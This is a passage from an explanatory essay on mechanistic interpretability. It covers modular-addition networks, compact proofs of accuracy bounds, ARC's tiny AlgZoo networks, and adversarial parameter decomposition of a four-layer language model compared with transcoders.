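This also explained an awkward result. The logits of the supposed Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (R² of 0.98 versus 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, much weaker frequency in each neuron, almost always double the main one. This second frequency contributes most to the right answer when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, which is where the Pizza method fails. Zhong and colleagues had seen such extra circles but judged that they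 played no significant role in the final predictions.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Within those 100, the integral was a good approximation for 82% of the frequencies. The explanation therefore holds for most of these networks, but not all. Researchers are still working on the details. In February 2026, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proposed an explanation of how a trained two-layer network uses its waves to carry out the addition "precisely".

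### Turning an explanation into a proof

Most of this evidence measures fit, such as variance explained or loss after an ablation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test. They use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, then judge the explanation by how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how short the proof is.

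You can prove the network's exact accuracy by brute force. For p = 113, this means running the network on all 12,769 pairs, which is easy but requires no understanding of the network and soon becomes impossible with more inputs. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation but is useless. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high lower bound on accuracy with far less computation than brute force.

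Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem, proved by hand, that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of a network with that architecture, whatever its weights. The second is the record of that calculation for the actual weights. Gross and colleagues estimate the proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation.

They tested the idea on 151 transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models get 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right. They work by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 77% of the attention when paired with 49, and nearly all of it when paired with 40.

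Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. Some of the results, averaged over the networks, were:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Run only simplified inputs | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also treat attention as depending only on a number's size, plus an error | 2^22 | 67.5% |
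| Use the cheapest treatment of attention and of the path around it | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The simplified inputs contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it is right on the input itself. Checking only the simplified inputs and reusing intermediate results cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step lowers it much more. The proof groups together the smaller numbers that are far enough below the maximum and assumes the most harmful of them, instead of checking each one separately. If the network might fail in that case, the proof counts every input in the group as wrong, including any the network gets right. The last two strategies save few or no operations in networks this small,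 but the work in their attention calculations grows more slowly with the size of the network.

This approach, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with the values that would do the most harm. Researchers therefore can't choose the ablation method, a choice that greatly affected the score of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. Unlike Wang and colleagues' completeness test, a proof also doesn't depend on testing a small sample of cases. For these reasons, proof is the strictest test of completeness available. Researchers may leave something out of the explanation only if they can prove a limit on the damage it could do, and any damage they can't rule out lowers the bound.

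### Why small errors ruin the bound

Much of the drop in the table comes from the difficulty of ruling out worst cases rather than from a poor explanation. The network's attention scores depend on a product of four matrices. The component of that product that makes the network attend to larger numbers is about 620 times as large as the next one, so the explanation omits very little. A proof can save computation by approximating each matrix separately instead of multiplying them. Each approximation leaves a small error, and if it isn't known how the errors combine, the proof has to allow for the worst combination. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy trivial.

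Suppose there are ten errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1 at random, and the right answer leads by 0.7. The errors overturn the answer only about 1% of the time. But in the worst case they add up to −1, so a proof that uses only their sizes can't establish that any of these answers is right.

Yip and colleagues had the same trouble with the MLP. Their integral was off by only 3 to 5%, but the best limit on the error they could prove without running every input was between 48% and 70%. Anything below 100% counts as meaningful, so this was a modest success. They saw that gaps between some rectangles partly cancel overlaps between others, but didn't know how to use this efficiently in a proof.

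A loose bound can therefore result from a bad explanation or merely from a weak proof. Some evidence suggests that the explanation matters too. Among proofs that treat attention as depending only on a number's size, the bound was generally tighter for networks where this was closer to true. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, a large network could have an excellent explanation that no short proof can confirm.

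The method still works with more inputs. For networks that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues used the simplified-input strategy to prove accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. Brute force on 20 numbers would need about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. It is less clear whether the method would work on larger and more complicated networks. The researchers couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

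Another objection is that accuracy is only one property of a network. A Clock network and a Pizza network can both be right on every input, so a bound on accuracy doesn't by itself identify the algorithm. The method would work for any score we can define formally for every input, but nobody can write down what counts as a good answer to every prompt a language model might get. A proof of 95% accuracy also doesn't limit what the network does on the other 5% of inputs, which might include the failures that worry people most.

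Even so, the account of modular addition comes closer to meeting all four demands than any description of a language model in the earlier sections. It nearly reproduces the output, predicts the effects of ablations, covers every input and fits on a page. But it took a lot of manual work on one very simple task, which is a reason to try decomposing weights automatically.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

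The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has tested whether researchers can fully understand even smaller networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they "more-or-less fully understand" has 32 parameters.

They treat an explanation as a calculation that estimates a network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on sample inputs, and they don't require a worst-case proof. An explanation passes their practical test if its estimate is at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computing. Their stricter test for full understanding, surprise accounting, adds up the bits of information in every unexpected fact the explanation relies on, plus any remaining surprise about the true accuracy. The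 total should be no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

The networks they have studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a few neurons as they go. The smallest reads two numbers and has two neurons and ten parameters. By studying it, ARC's researchers worked out a perfect version by hand. For each new number x, it computes

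new first neuron = ReLU(second − first + x)

new second neuron = ReLU(first − second − x)

Both neurons start at 0. If the input is 3 and then 1, they become (3, 0) and then (0, 2). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or −2, and the score for the second position is the second neuron minus the first, or 2. The network correctly picks the second position because its score is higher.

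The trained version errs on about one in 13,000 inputs. ARC's researchers derived almost exactly that rate from the weights with a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. Their explanation used about 40 bits, with 18 for checking signs and which of two numbers was larger, and 22 for two near-equalities that hold to within one part in 2^11. They think this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, so they count the network as fully understood.

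The next network has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. A case-by-case check would have been too long to count as an explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to estimate the network's accuracy. This method was about as efficient as sampling. They are less sure that they fully understand this network.

They could not fully explain a network of 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers, has 16 neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. They found out what five of the neurons do. Several of these track the largest number so far with one position left out, which is useful because the largest number left after excluding the maximum is the runner-up. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 neurons, so it can't be a neuron-for-neuron copy of the trained network, and they could not match most of the trained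 neurons to it. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the neurons become more complex. By their standard the explanation is incomplete because it doesn't give a good enough estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

The number of weights isn't the only obstacle, since the networks that Gross and colleagues studied have about 19 times as many as ARC's 432-parameter network. Those larger networks have one dominant component in their attention and a simple copying step, and the test was different. Still, ARC's result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely. Its researchers say an estimate that matched sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), an August 2026 talk about ARC's networks, still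 described that target as surprisingly difficult to reach.

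## A language model's weights split into components

ARC's researchers tried to explain a network with 432 weights by reading them by hand, and did not fully succeed. Even a small language model has more than 100,000 times as many, so explaining one from its weights requires an automatic method. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and later at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have published three such methods since January 2025. Each splits the weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with the aim that the model needs only a few of the parts for any one input.

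### Why look in the weights

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for a network's mechanisms in its parameters, which they consider natural because training works by changing them. They reject a neuron-by-neuron account, though it would also be accurate, because it would be needlessly long and because a single neuron is often involved in several unrelated tasks.

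Braun and colleagues write all the weights as one long vector and look for a set of vectors, called parameter components, that add up to it. Suppose a network uses a single mechanism, which may involve several neurons in several layers, to store the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that one parameter component implements this fact. When the network uses the fact, changing the weights along that component changes the output. On any other text, subtracting the whole component would leave the output unchanged.

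Many sets of vectors add up to the same weights, so they ask for three properties:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Together, these properties are meant to give the shortest description of what the network does on each input. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test for circuits compares only outputs. The first property is stricter, because different weights can produce the same output.

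### From attributions to random ablation

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as a component's weights change, to estimate how much each component matters on a given input. It keeps the k components with the highest scores, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. It also penalizes components that involve more directions or layers than necessary. Braun and colleagues tried this on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread each mechanism over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms with small errors.

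*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) explained why this method would struggle with larger networks. Each component takes up as much memory as the entire network, so 10,000 components of a network with 28 million weights would require 280 billion numbers. The user has to choose k in advance, and a wrong choice spoils the components, much as the wrong number of active latents spoils a feature dictionary. The method also relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

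The stochastic method, which replaced the attribution-based method, splits each weight matrix separately into pieces that can each be stored as two vectors. Instead of fixing k, it learns how important each piece is on each input. It tests these values by removing the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts and checking the output. The method recovered the mechanisms in all the earlier networks and in two harder ones that the attribution-based method could hardly handle, but all of these were toy networks whose mechanisms were already known.

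### How the adversarial method works

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes the third method, adversarial parameter decomposition, and applies it to a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It measures how much of the direction v is in its input and writes that amount of the direction u to its output. Component A of the four-weight layer was an example, since it both read and wrote the direction (1, 1). A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

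The last term, Δ, is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. Including it makes the total exact by definition, so an exact total doesn't show that the subcomponents account for all of the weights. The method therefore treats Δ as unneeded on every input, and training keeps it small.

A second neural network, the causal importance function, takes the model's activations as input and gives each subcomponent a number g between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the model's output, and 0 means that a researcher should be able to remove it, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The function and the subcomponents are trained together. As the function learns which subcomponents are necessary for the model's output, the subcomponents change so that fewer are necessary.

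To test these numbers, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) r, with r between 0 and 1

If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, so the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask equals r and can take any value from 0 (fully off) to 1 (fully on). If g is 0.4, the mask can take any value from 0.4 to 1. The KL divergence then measures how much the predictions of the model with masked weights differ from the original's.

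Ideally, no choice of r would change the predictions. Nobody can check every choice, because each r can take infinitely many values and there are tens of thousands of subcomponents. The stochastic method draws the values at random. The adversarial method also searches for harmful ones by repeatedly adjusting r in whichever direction increases the KL divergence. Bushnaq and colleagues added this search because training only with random ablation produced a decomposition whose unneeded parts could be ablated in ways that made the predictions worse than random guesses.

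Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under the most harmful ablation the search finds |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under random ablation |
| Importance minimality | High importance values |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
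| Remainder | The squared size of Δ |

The importance term adds up the values of g, each raised to a power that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A value of 0.1 contributes 0.01 at the start and about 0.4 at the end, so the term comes closer to counting the subcomponents the model needs.

The frequency term penalizes subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs on different texts. Splitting such a subcomponent in two would not lower the importance term, because one half would still be needed on each text, but it would lower the frequency term. Without the powers, a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens contributes n log₂(1 + n) to the frequency term. One that is fully important on four tokens contributes 9.3, while two that are fully important on two tokens each contribute 6.3 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for this formula but settled on it largely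 by trial and error.

### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

A weaker test would remove all the unneeded parts at once and only then check the output. It would miss parts that cancel each other, such as the pair that adds +5 and −5. Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, a worthless decomposition that would pass this test perfectly.

For each text in the training data, someone could invent a component that produces the original model's output on that text, and mark it as important only there. They could then add a final component, equal to the original weights minus all the others, and mark it as unimportant everywhere. The components would add up to the original weights, each training text would need only one, and every output on those texts would match the original model's. But this decomposition would only be a lookup table of the training data, which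 someone could make without looking inside the network, and it would not help with a new text.

A network with a single weight shows how the stricter rule excludes the lookup table. Let the weight be 3, so the network multiplies its input by 3, and let the training inputs be 1, 2 and 5. The lookup table has a component of 3 for each input, plus a final component of −6 so that all four sum to 3. On the input 1, the first component alone gives the correct output, 3. Under the stricter rule, the other three components can have any strength from fully off to fully on. Fully turning on the component for the input 2 as well raises both the total weight and the output to 6. Depending on the masks, the total weight can be anywhere from −3 to 9, so the lookup table fails. The correct description, a single component of 3, passes because it has no unneeded components.

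The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose one text needs the set of components S₁ and another needs S₂. Under the rule, extra components must not harm the output on either text, so a network made from both sets should give nearly the right output on both. In the four-weight layer, the input (1, 1) needs only A and (1, −1) needs only B, and A + B is correct for both. Summing two components from the lookup table gives a weight of 6, which is wrong for both inputs.

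Bushnaq and colleagues hope to start by explaining what the model does on single texts, combine these explanations into accounts of narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and continue until they cover the whole model, as a complete description must. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 was never meant to provide that coverage.

However, the rule misses backups. If either of two parts can do a job alone, training can mark one as needed and the other as unneeded, because changing the second doesn't affect the output while the first stays on. The description then omits the second part, which Wang and colleagues' completeness test would detect.

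### A model with four layers

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 of these were still in use, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token position, or 2.1% of those in use.

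The complete list of subcomponents is not obviously shorter than the weights. Each subcomponent's two vectors together contain either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so the 9,972 subcomponents in use contain between 15 and 38 million, while the original matrices contain about 28 million. But explaining a single token takes fewer than 800,000 numbers.

Even 800,000 numbers are too many for a person to read, so Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents, in about eight words each. One in the second layer, for example, responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. The labels for a single token would total about 1,600 words, which a person could read but might find hard to turn into an explanation. The labels are also sometimes incomplete. For example, the labels for two subcomponents didn't mention that both responded mainly to tokens near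 the beginning of the text.

To see how much of the model's performance the subcomponents preserve, the researchers measured the cross-entropy loss with the remainder left out:

| Weights used | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Random masks between importance and 1 | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

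The remainder contributes very little on ordinary text. With only the needed subcomponents, the loss rises by 0.23, so the geometric mean of the probabilities for the correct next token falls by about a fifth. This error is noticeable, although the researchers had replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once. Leaving the unneeded subcomponents on at random strengths gave a lower loss than removing them, so together they seem to contribute something.

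### When a search chooses the ablation

The adversarial results are much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the single ablation that did the most harm when applied to all 128 texts of 512 tokens each. They could weaken a subcomponent only as far as its importance value allowed.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
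| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model still writes text that isn't complete nonsense. After 160 steps, its predictions are far worse than blind guessing, since giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. The search changed only what the method classifies as unneeded, so the decomposition fails by the strict rule.

One likely reason is that the search was weaker during training, when it took only three steps per batch of text, though it kept its progress from one batch to the next. Bushnaq and colleagues call their search relatively primitive and suspect that a better one would produce a much more robust decomposition.

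They also argue that a good decomposition shouldn't withstand every ablation. In a model with superposition, each idle circuit adds a little interference to the output. These effects mostly cancel, like the small errors in the proofs about arithmetic networks, but a search over ablations can find one that removes only the negative effects and leaves a total large enough to change the output. It would be odd to conclude from this that every idle circuit was important on that input.

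For this reason, they apply the same ablation to all the texts in the evaluation. Interference varies from text to text, so one ablation can't exploit all of it, but a systematic fault in the decomposition will do damage on many texts. The divergence of 40.2 is therefore harder to dismiss as interference, because the ablation that caused it had to work across 128 texts.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations people are likely to make in practice. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter on biology texts, and would want the model to behave as before on everything else. That choice is unlikely to be one of the rare combinations that ruin the model. This standard is reasonable for editing a model, but meeting it doesn't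 show that explanations of single texts will combine into an explanation of the whole model. The researchers say that this remains unclear for their decomposition.

### Six subcomponents or 150

An explanation can omit a lot when nobody searches for harmful ablations. For example, in the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest subcomponents that would preserve this prediction.

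They first removed all but six subcomponents completely, without random or adversarial masks, and found that these six were enough to produce "her". Four of them use attention in the last layer to carry information about being female from "princess" to "lost". The other two respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns that might follow it. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, and the model also produced "her" when "princess" was replaced with "lady".

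The explanation using six subcomponents is short and makes sense, and it gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does. But when the researchers searched for harmful ablations of the other subcomponents for just four steps, that probability fell below 0.0005. It fell because the six subcomponents can't counteract the parts of the model that make other words more likely.

When the researchers included random and adversarial ablation in the selection, they needed 150 subcomponents. The strongest influences in this larger set came from almost the same two paths. Under the same kind of harmful ablation, the probability of "her" rose to 0.443, a large improvement but still below the model's 0.586, so even 150 subcomponents leave something out. Meeting the second demand more fully made the fourth much harder to meet, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all 150 subcomponents.

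They repeated the experiment with "The prince lost his crown" and again found a set of six subcomponents. Four of these fired in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with this set, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model may predict male pronouns unless something in the text contradicts this. The larger sets for the two prompts shared 95 subcomponents at the same positions, which is some evidence that the method finds reusable parts.

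Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much circuit research, because most search methods choose a circuit without testing it against harmful ablations. Wang and colleagues did search for harmful removals, but they removed heads inside their circuit, whereas this search varies the parts outside it, so a circuit could pass either test and fail the other.

### Attention to the previous token

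Language models often have a head that mostly attends to the token just before the current one. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 includes two of these, called Previous Token Heads. In the second layer of the four-layer model, one of the six heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The decomposition suggests that this head isn't solely responsible for the behaviour.

An attention score splits into a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, as it does for features. Bushnaq and colleagues can calculate what each pair contributes in each head and at each distance between tokens. They noticed one pair in which the query subcomponent was needed on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. In several heads, this pair contributed most at short distances.

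They then removed the query subcomponent, and attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had strongly attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. This is good evidence for a single mechanism spread over several heads. A circuit with heads as its nodes could include all of these heads, but it would not show that they rely on the same two subcomponents.

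The researchers also asked whether the heads all copy the same information from the previous token. The directions that each head reads from overlapped little more than those of random matrices, and sometimes less. This weakly suggests that the heads collect different information, perhaps because a single head can't carry all of it.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the decomposition of this layer is "somewhat pathological". The layer has only 848 subcomponents in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in each of the others, and its MLP subcomponents interact unusually often. The attention result may still hold because it rests on a direct ablation, but it would be more convincing in a layer without these problems.

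### Missing weights and unexplained interactions

The decomposition omits the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors and, in this model, also turns the final vectors into predictions. This matrix contains about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters, so the decomposition describes less than half of the weights, although the omitted ones have a comparatively simple function.

A bigger gap is how the neurons between the two matrices of an MLP behave. Each neuron adds up contributions from many subcomponents before it applies its nonlinear function, so the effect of one subcomponent can depend on the others. Suppose two subcomponents contribute +2 and −3 to a ReLU neuron. The first alone would make the neuron output 2, but together they make it output 0. The decomposition identifies the subcomponents on either side of the neurons but doesn't give a simple rule connecting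 them, so the graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues draw have the same basic limitation as the graphs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers have some reason to hope these interactions are simple, because interference between unrelated mechanisms at the same neurons would cause mistakes, so training should discourage it. As a first check, they measured how often pairs of subcomponents push strongly on the same neurons at the same token. In the first layer, most pairs interacted weakly. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of related subcomponents, or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost all the others. They call this measure crude, and it doesn't show how much the interactions affect the model's output.

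The method also chooses its parts by how few weights the model needs on each input, which isn't the same as how simple the computation is. Bushnaq and colleagues say nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. A rank-one matrix takes little space to write down, but its effects on later neurons could still be complicated.

### Parts that every token needs

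Another objection is that the method has no basis for separating mechanisms that are all active on every token, because it separates mechanisms by finding inputs that need one but not another. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers unchanged, and both vary freely on every input. Any two perpendicular directions would describe the layer equally well, and the model would nearly always need both. The two directions together have a clear function, but the method's way of dividing that function in two would be arbitrary.

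The previous-token result is a partial answer, because the method did find a mechanism that almost every token uses. The method can probably handle a few such mechanisms. It would have more difficulty if many of them shared a layer and were always needed together, because their importance values would all be high and the decomposition might leave a large block that it can't usefully divide.

The causal importance function's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. A network that large could in principle work out the right answer itself and encode it in its choice of subcomponents, as the lookup table does. Random and adversarial masks are meant to prevent this by switching unneeded subcomponents back on. This works only as far as the decomposition is robust, and that robustness breaks down under a long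 search.

### Different runs and other models

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they wrote, compared with about 0.13 for both before training. The matches are thus far closer than chance would produce, but the runs don't yield the same subcomponents. The researchers suspect there may be many equally faithful decompositions, in which case a complete description need not be unique.

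Evidence from other models is limited. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple stories. Its subcomponents and graphs were cleaner, but the text was much less varied. They mention that Christensen and Riggs had used the earlier stochastic method on a single layer of GPT-2 small. That work did not measure how well the decomposition withstood harmful ablations, which is the property the adversarial method was designed to improve. The code for the adversarial method is public, so other researchers can run its adversarial search on their own decompositions.

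## Weight components and feature dictionaries compared on one model

Researchers tested most of the descriptions in the earlier sections on different models, so the scores don't show which kind is best. Bushnaq and colleagues compared two kinds directly. They had split the weights of a four-layer model into subcomponents, and they trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model. They then ran the same tests on the subcomponents and the transcoders.

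The developers of one of the competing methods therefore ran the comparison and chose the tests. However, Bart Bussmann, who trained the transcoders, knew the rival method well because he had worked on the study of feature dictionaries by Leask and colleagues. In a short post about the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say only that their approach compares "somewhat favourably" with transcoders. But according to the published settings, the weight decomposition trained on about 13 billion tokens of text and each transcoder on only 500 million. Longer training might have helped the transcoders, unless they had already stopped improving.

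### Three ways to count active parts

A description that uses more parts on each token usually stays closer to the original model, but leaves more to explain. Because a single score can't capture this trade-off, researchers plot the increase in the model's loss against the number of active parts at several settings. One method is clearly better only if its loss is lower at every number of active parts.

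Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the cross-entropy loss increased. The transcoders had dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 latents, with 8 to 64 active per token.

It is unclear what should count as one part. A subcomponent of either MLP weight matrix contains 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. A latent in a per-layer transcoder reads one direction of 768 numbers and writes another, so it has about 1,536. A cross-layer latent in the first layer writes to all four layers, so it also has about 3,840.

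Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways. To see how much the choice matters, suppose that every weight matrix and every layer's dictionary has ten active parts:

| What is counted | Weight subcomponents | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per matrix or dictionary | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Active parts behind the last MLP's output | 20 | 10 | 40 |
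| Numbers in all the active parts | 307,200 | 61,440 | 107,520 |

The weight subcomponents look as efficient as the transcoders in the first row, but one-fifth as efficient as the per-layer transcoder in the third.

With each method trained in its usual way, the subcomponents raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder did for the same number of active parts, however the parts were counted. The third count makes this result more convincing because it allows a per-layer transcoder 50 active latents for every ten active subcomponents in each of an MLP's two matrices.

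But the usual training gives the subcomponents an advantage. They are trained to preserve the model's final predictions, which the test measures, while transcoders are trained to reproduce each MLP's output.

### The same objective for both methods

Bushnaq and colleagues then retrained the transcoders to preserve the model's final predictions too. This required another choice. When all four MLPs are replaced, the second transcoder can receive either the activations of the original model (clean inputs) or activations that already contain the first transcoder's errors. They trained some transcoders each way, and others with only one MLP replaced at a time. Then they tested them under conditions they had and hadn't trained for:

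| Description | Increase in loss, same conditions as in training | Increase in loss, different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with earlier errors |
| Per-layer transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four in place |
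| Weight subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The subcomponents lost their advantage when compared with a per-layer transcoder trained for clean inputs and 16 active latents. Under those conditions, the transcoder raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the subcomponents.

The transcoders did much worse when the conditions changed, because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. Suppose the first transcoder's output is always 0.5 too high, and the second learns to subtract 0.5. The pair reproduces the model's output well, but the second transcoder doesn't compute what the second MLP does. If it receives the correct value, its output is 0.5 too low.

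Bushnaq and colleagues regard the subcomponents' higher loss as a consequence of making them faithful to the model. They attribute the steadier results to training with random and adversarial masks, which exposed the subcomponents to many different conditions, and to the fact that the masked model still uses the original architecture. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each transcoder trained under only one set of conditions. A transcoder trained under all of them in turn might have been just as steady.

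The exact figures also deserve some caution. Keeping only the needed subcomponents in the attention matrices as well should do more harm, but the increase measured in that case was 0.23, which is hard to reconcile with an increase of 0.32 to 0.42 here.

Researchers outside Goodfire also found that which method does better depends on the measure. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellows programme, compares transcoders with a model's own MLP neurons, keeping only the most active neurons on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, keeping only those neurons worked badly at first. The researchers then trained one extra matrix to correct the output of the neurons they kept. With that correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but the transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output much more accurately.

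Further corrections reduced the neurons' reconstruction error without improving the predictions, so some of what a transcoder reproduces may matter little to the model's behaviour. However, the correcting matrix was trained partly on the predictions, and transcoders usually aren't, so this comparison has the same weakness as Bushnaq and colleagues' first comparison.

### Pretraining compute recovered

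Loss increases are hard to compare across models, because an increase of 0.2 may be trivial for one model and serious for another. One attempt at a common scale is *pretraining compute recovered*. Researchers measure the loss of the model with its replacement parts, then find the point in training when the original model had the same loss. If that point came a tenth of the way through training, the replacement recovers 10% of the compute.

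For the four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues report:

| Weights used | Compute recovered |
|---|---|
| All subcomponents | 82% |
| Random masks between importance and 1 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 8% |

Using all the subcomponents raises the loss by only 0.01, but that is equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute. The loss falls very slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

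The only other result they know of is for GPT-4, where a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents, replacing the activations at a single layer, recovered 10%. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their 8% to 27% favourable by comparison, since they masked the attention and MLP matrices in every layer. That is a fair point, but there are several problems with the comparison:

- The 27% comes from runs in which the unneeded subcomponents stayed on at random strengths. A sparse autoencoder leaves out every inactive latent, so 8% to 12% is the closer match.
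- GPT-4 is vastly larger and can do far more, so there is much more for a description to miss.
- The scale depends on how long each model trained. The four-layer model saw about 52 billion tokens, or nearly 800 for each of its parameters. If a model stops training while its loss is still falling quickly, the same increase in loss costs it less compute.

Bushnaq and colleagues mention the last problem themselves. I would read nothing into the difference between 10% and 12%.

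### What happens to spare capacity

Feature dictionaries tend to split their latents as they grow. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the weight method does not favor such splitting, because the masks would reveal many narrow copies of one mechanism just as they reveal a lookup table.

To test this, they repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of available subcomponents. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were in use, meaning active at least once per million tokens. (The figure of 9,972 from the main run uses a different threshold.) The loss and the number of active subcomponents per token stayed about the same. The number of transcoder latents in use, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

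This is good evidence that the method leaves spare capacity unused. An earlier version split subcomponents when the pressure to use few of them was too strong, but Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the splitting to a mathematical error they have since corrected.

Runs can produce a steady number of parts without finding the same ones. Two parts counted as a match if the directions in which they write had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the latents in the small per-layer transcoder, 57% had more than one match in the large one, which suggests that latents split as the transcoder grows. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest run.

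The low figure of 2.7% may reflect differences between runs as much as an absence of splitting. Between runs of the same size, a subcomponent's closest counterpart had an average write-direction similarity of only 0.48. Many subcomponents therefore probably had no match above 0.5, let alone two.

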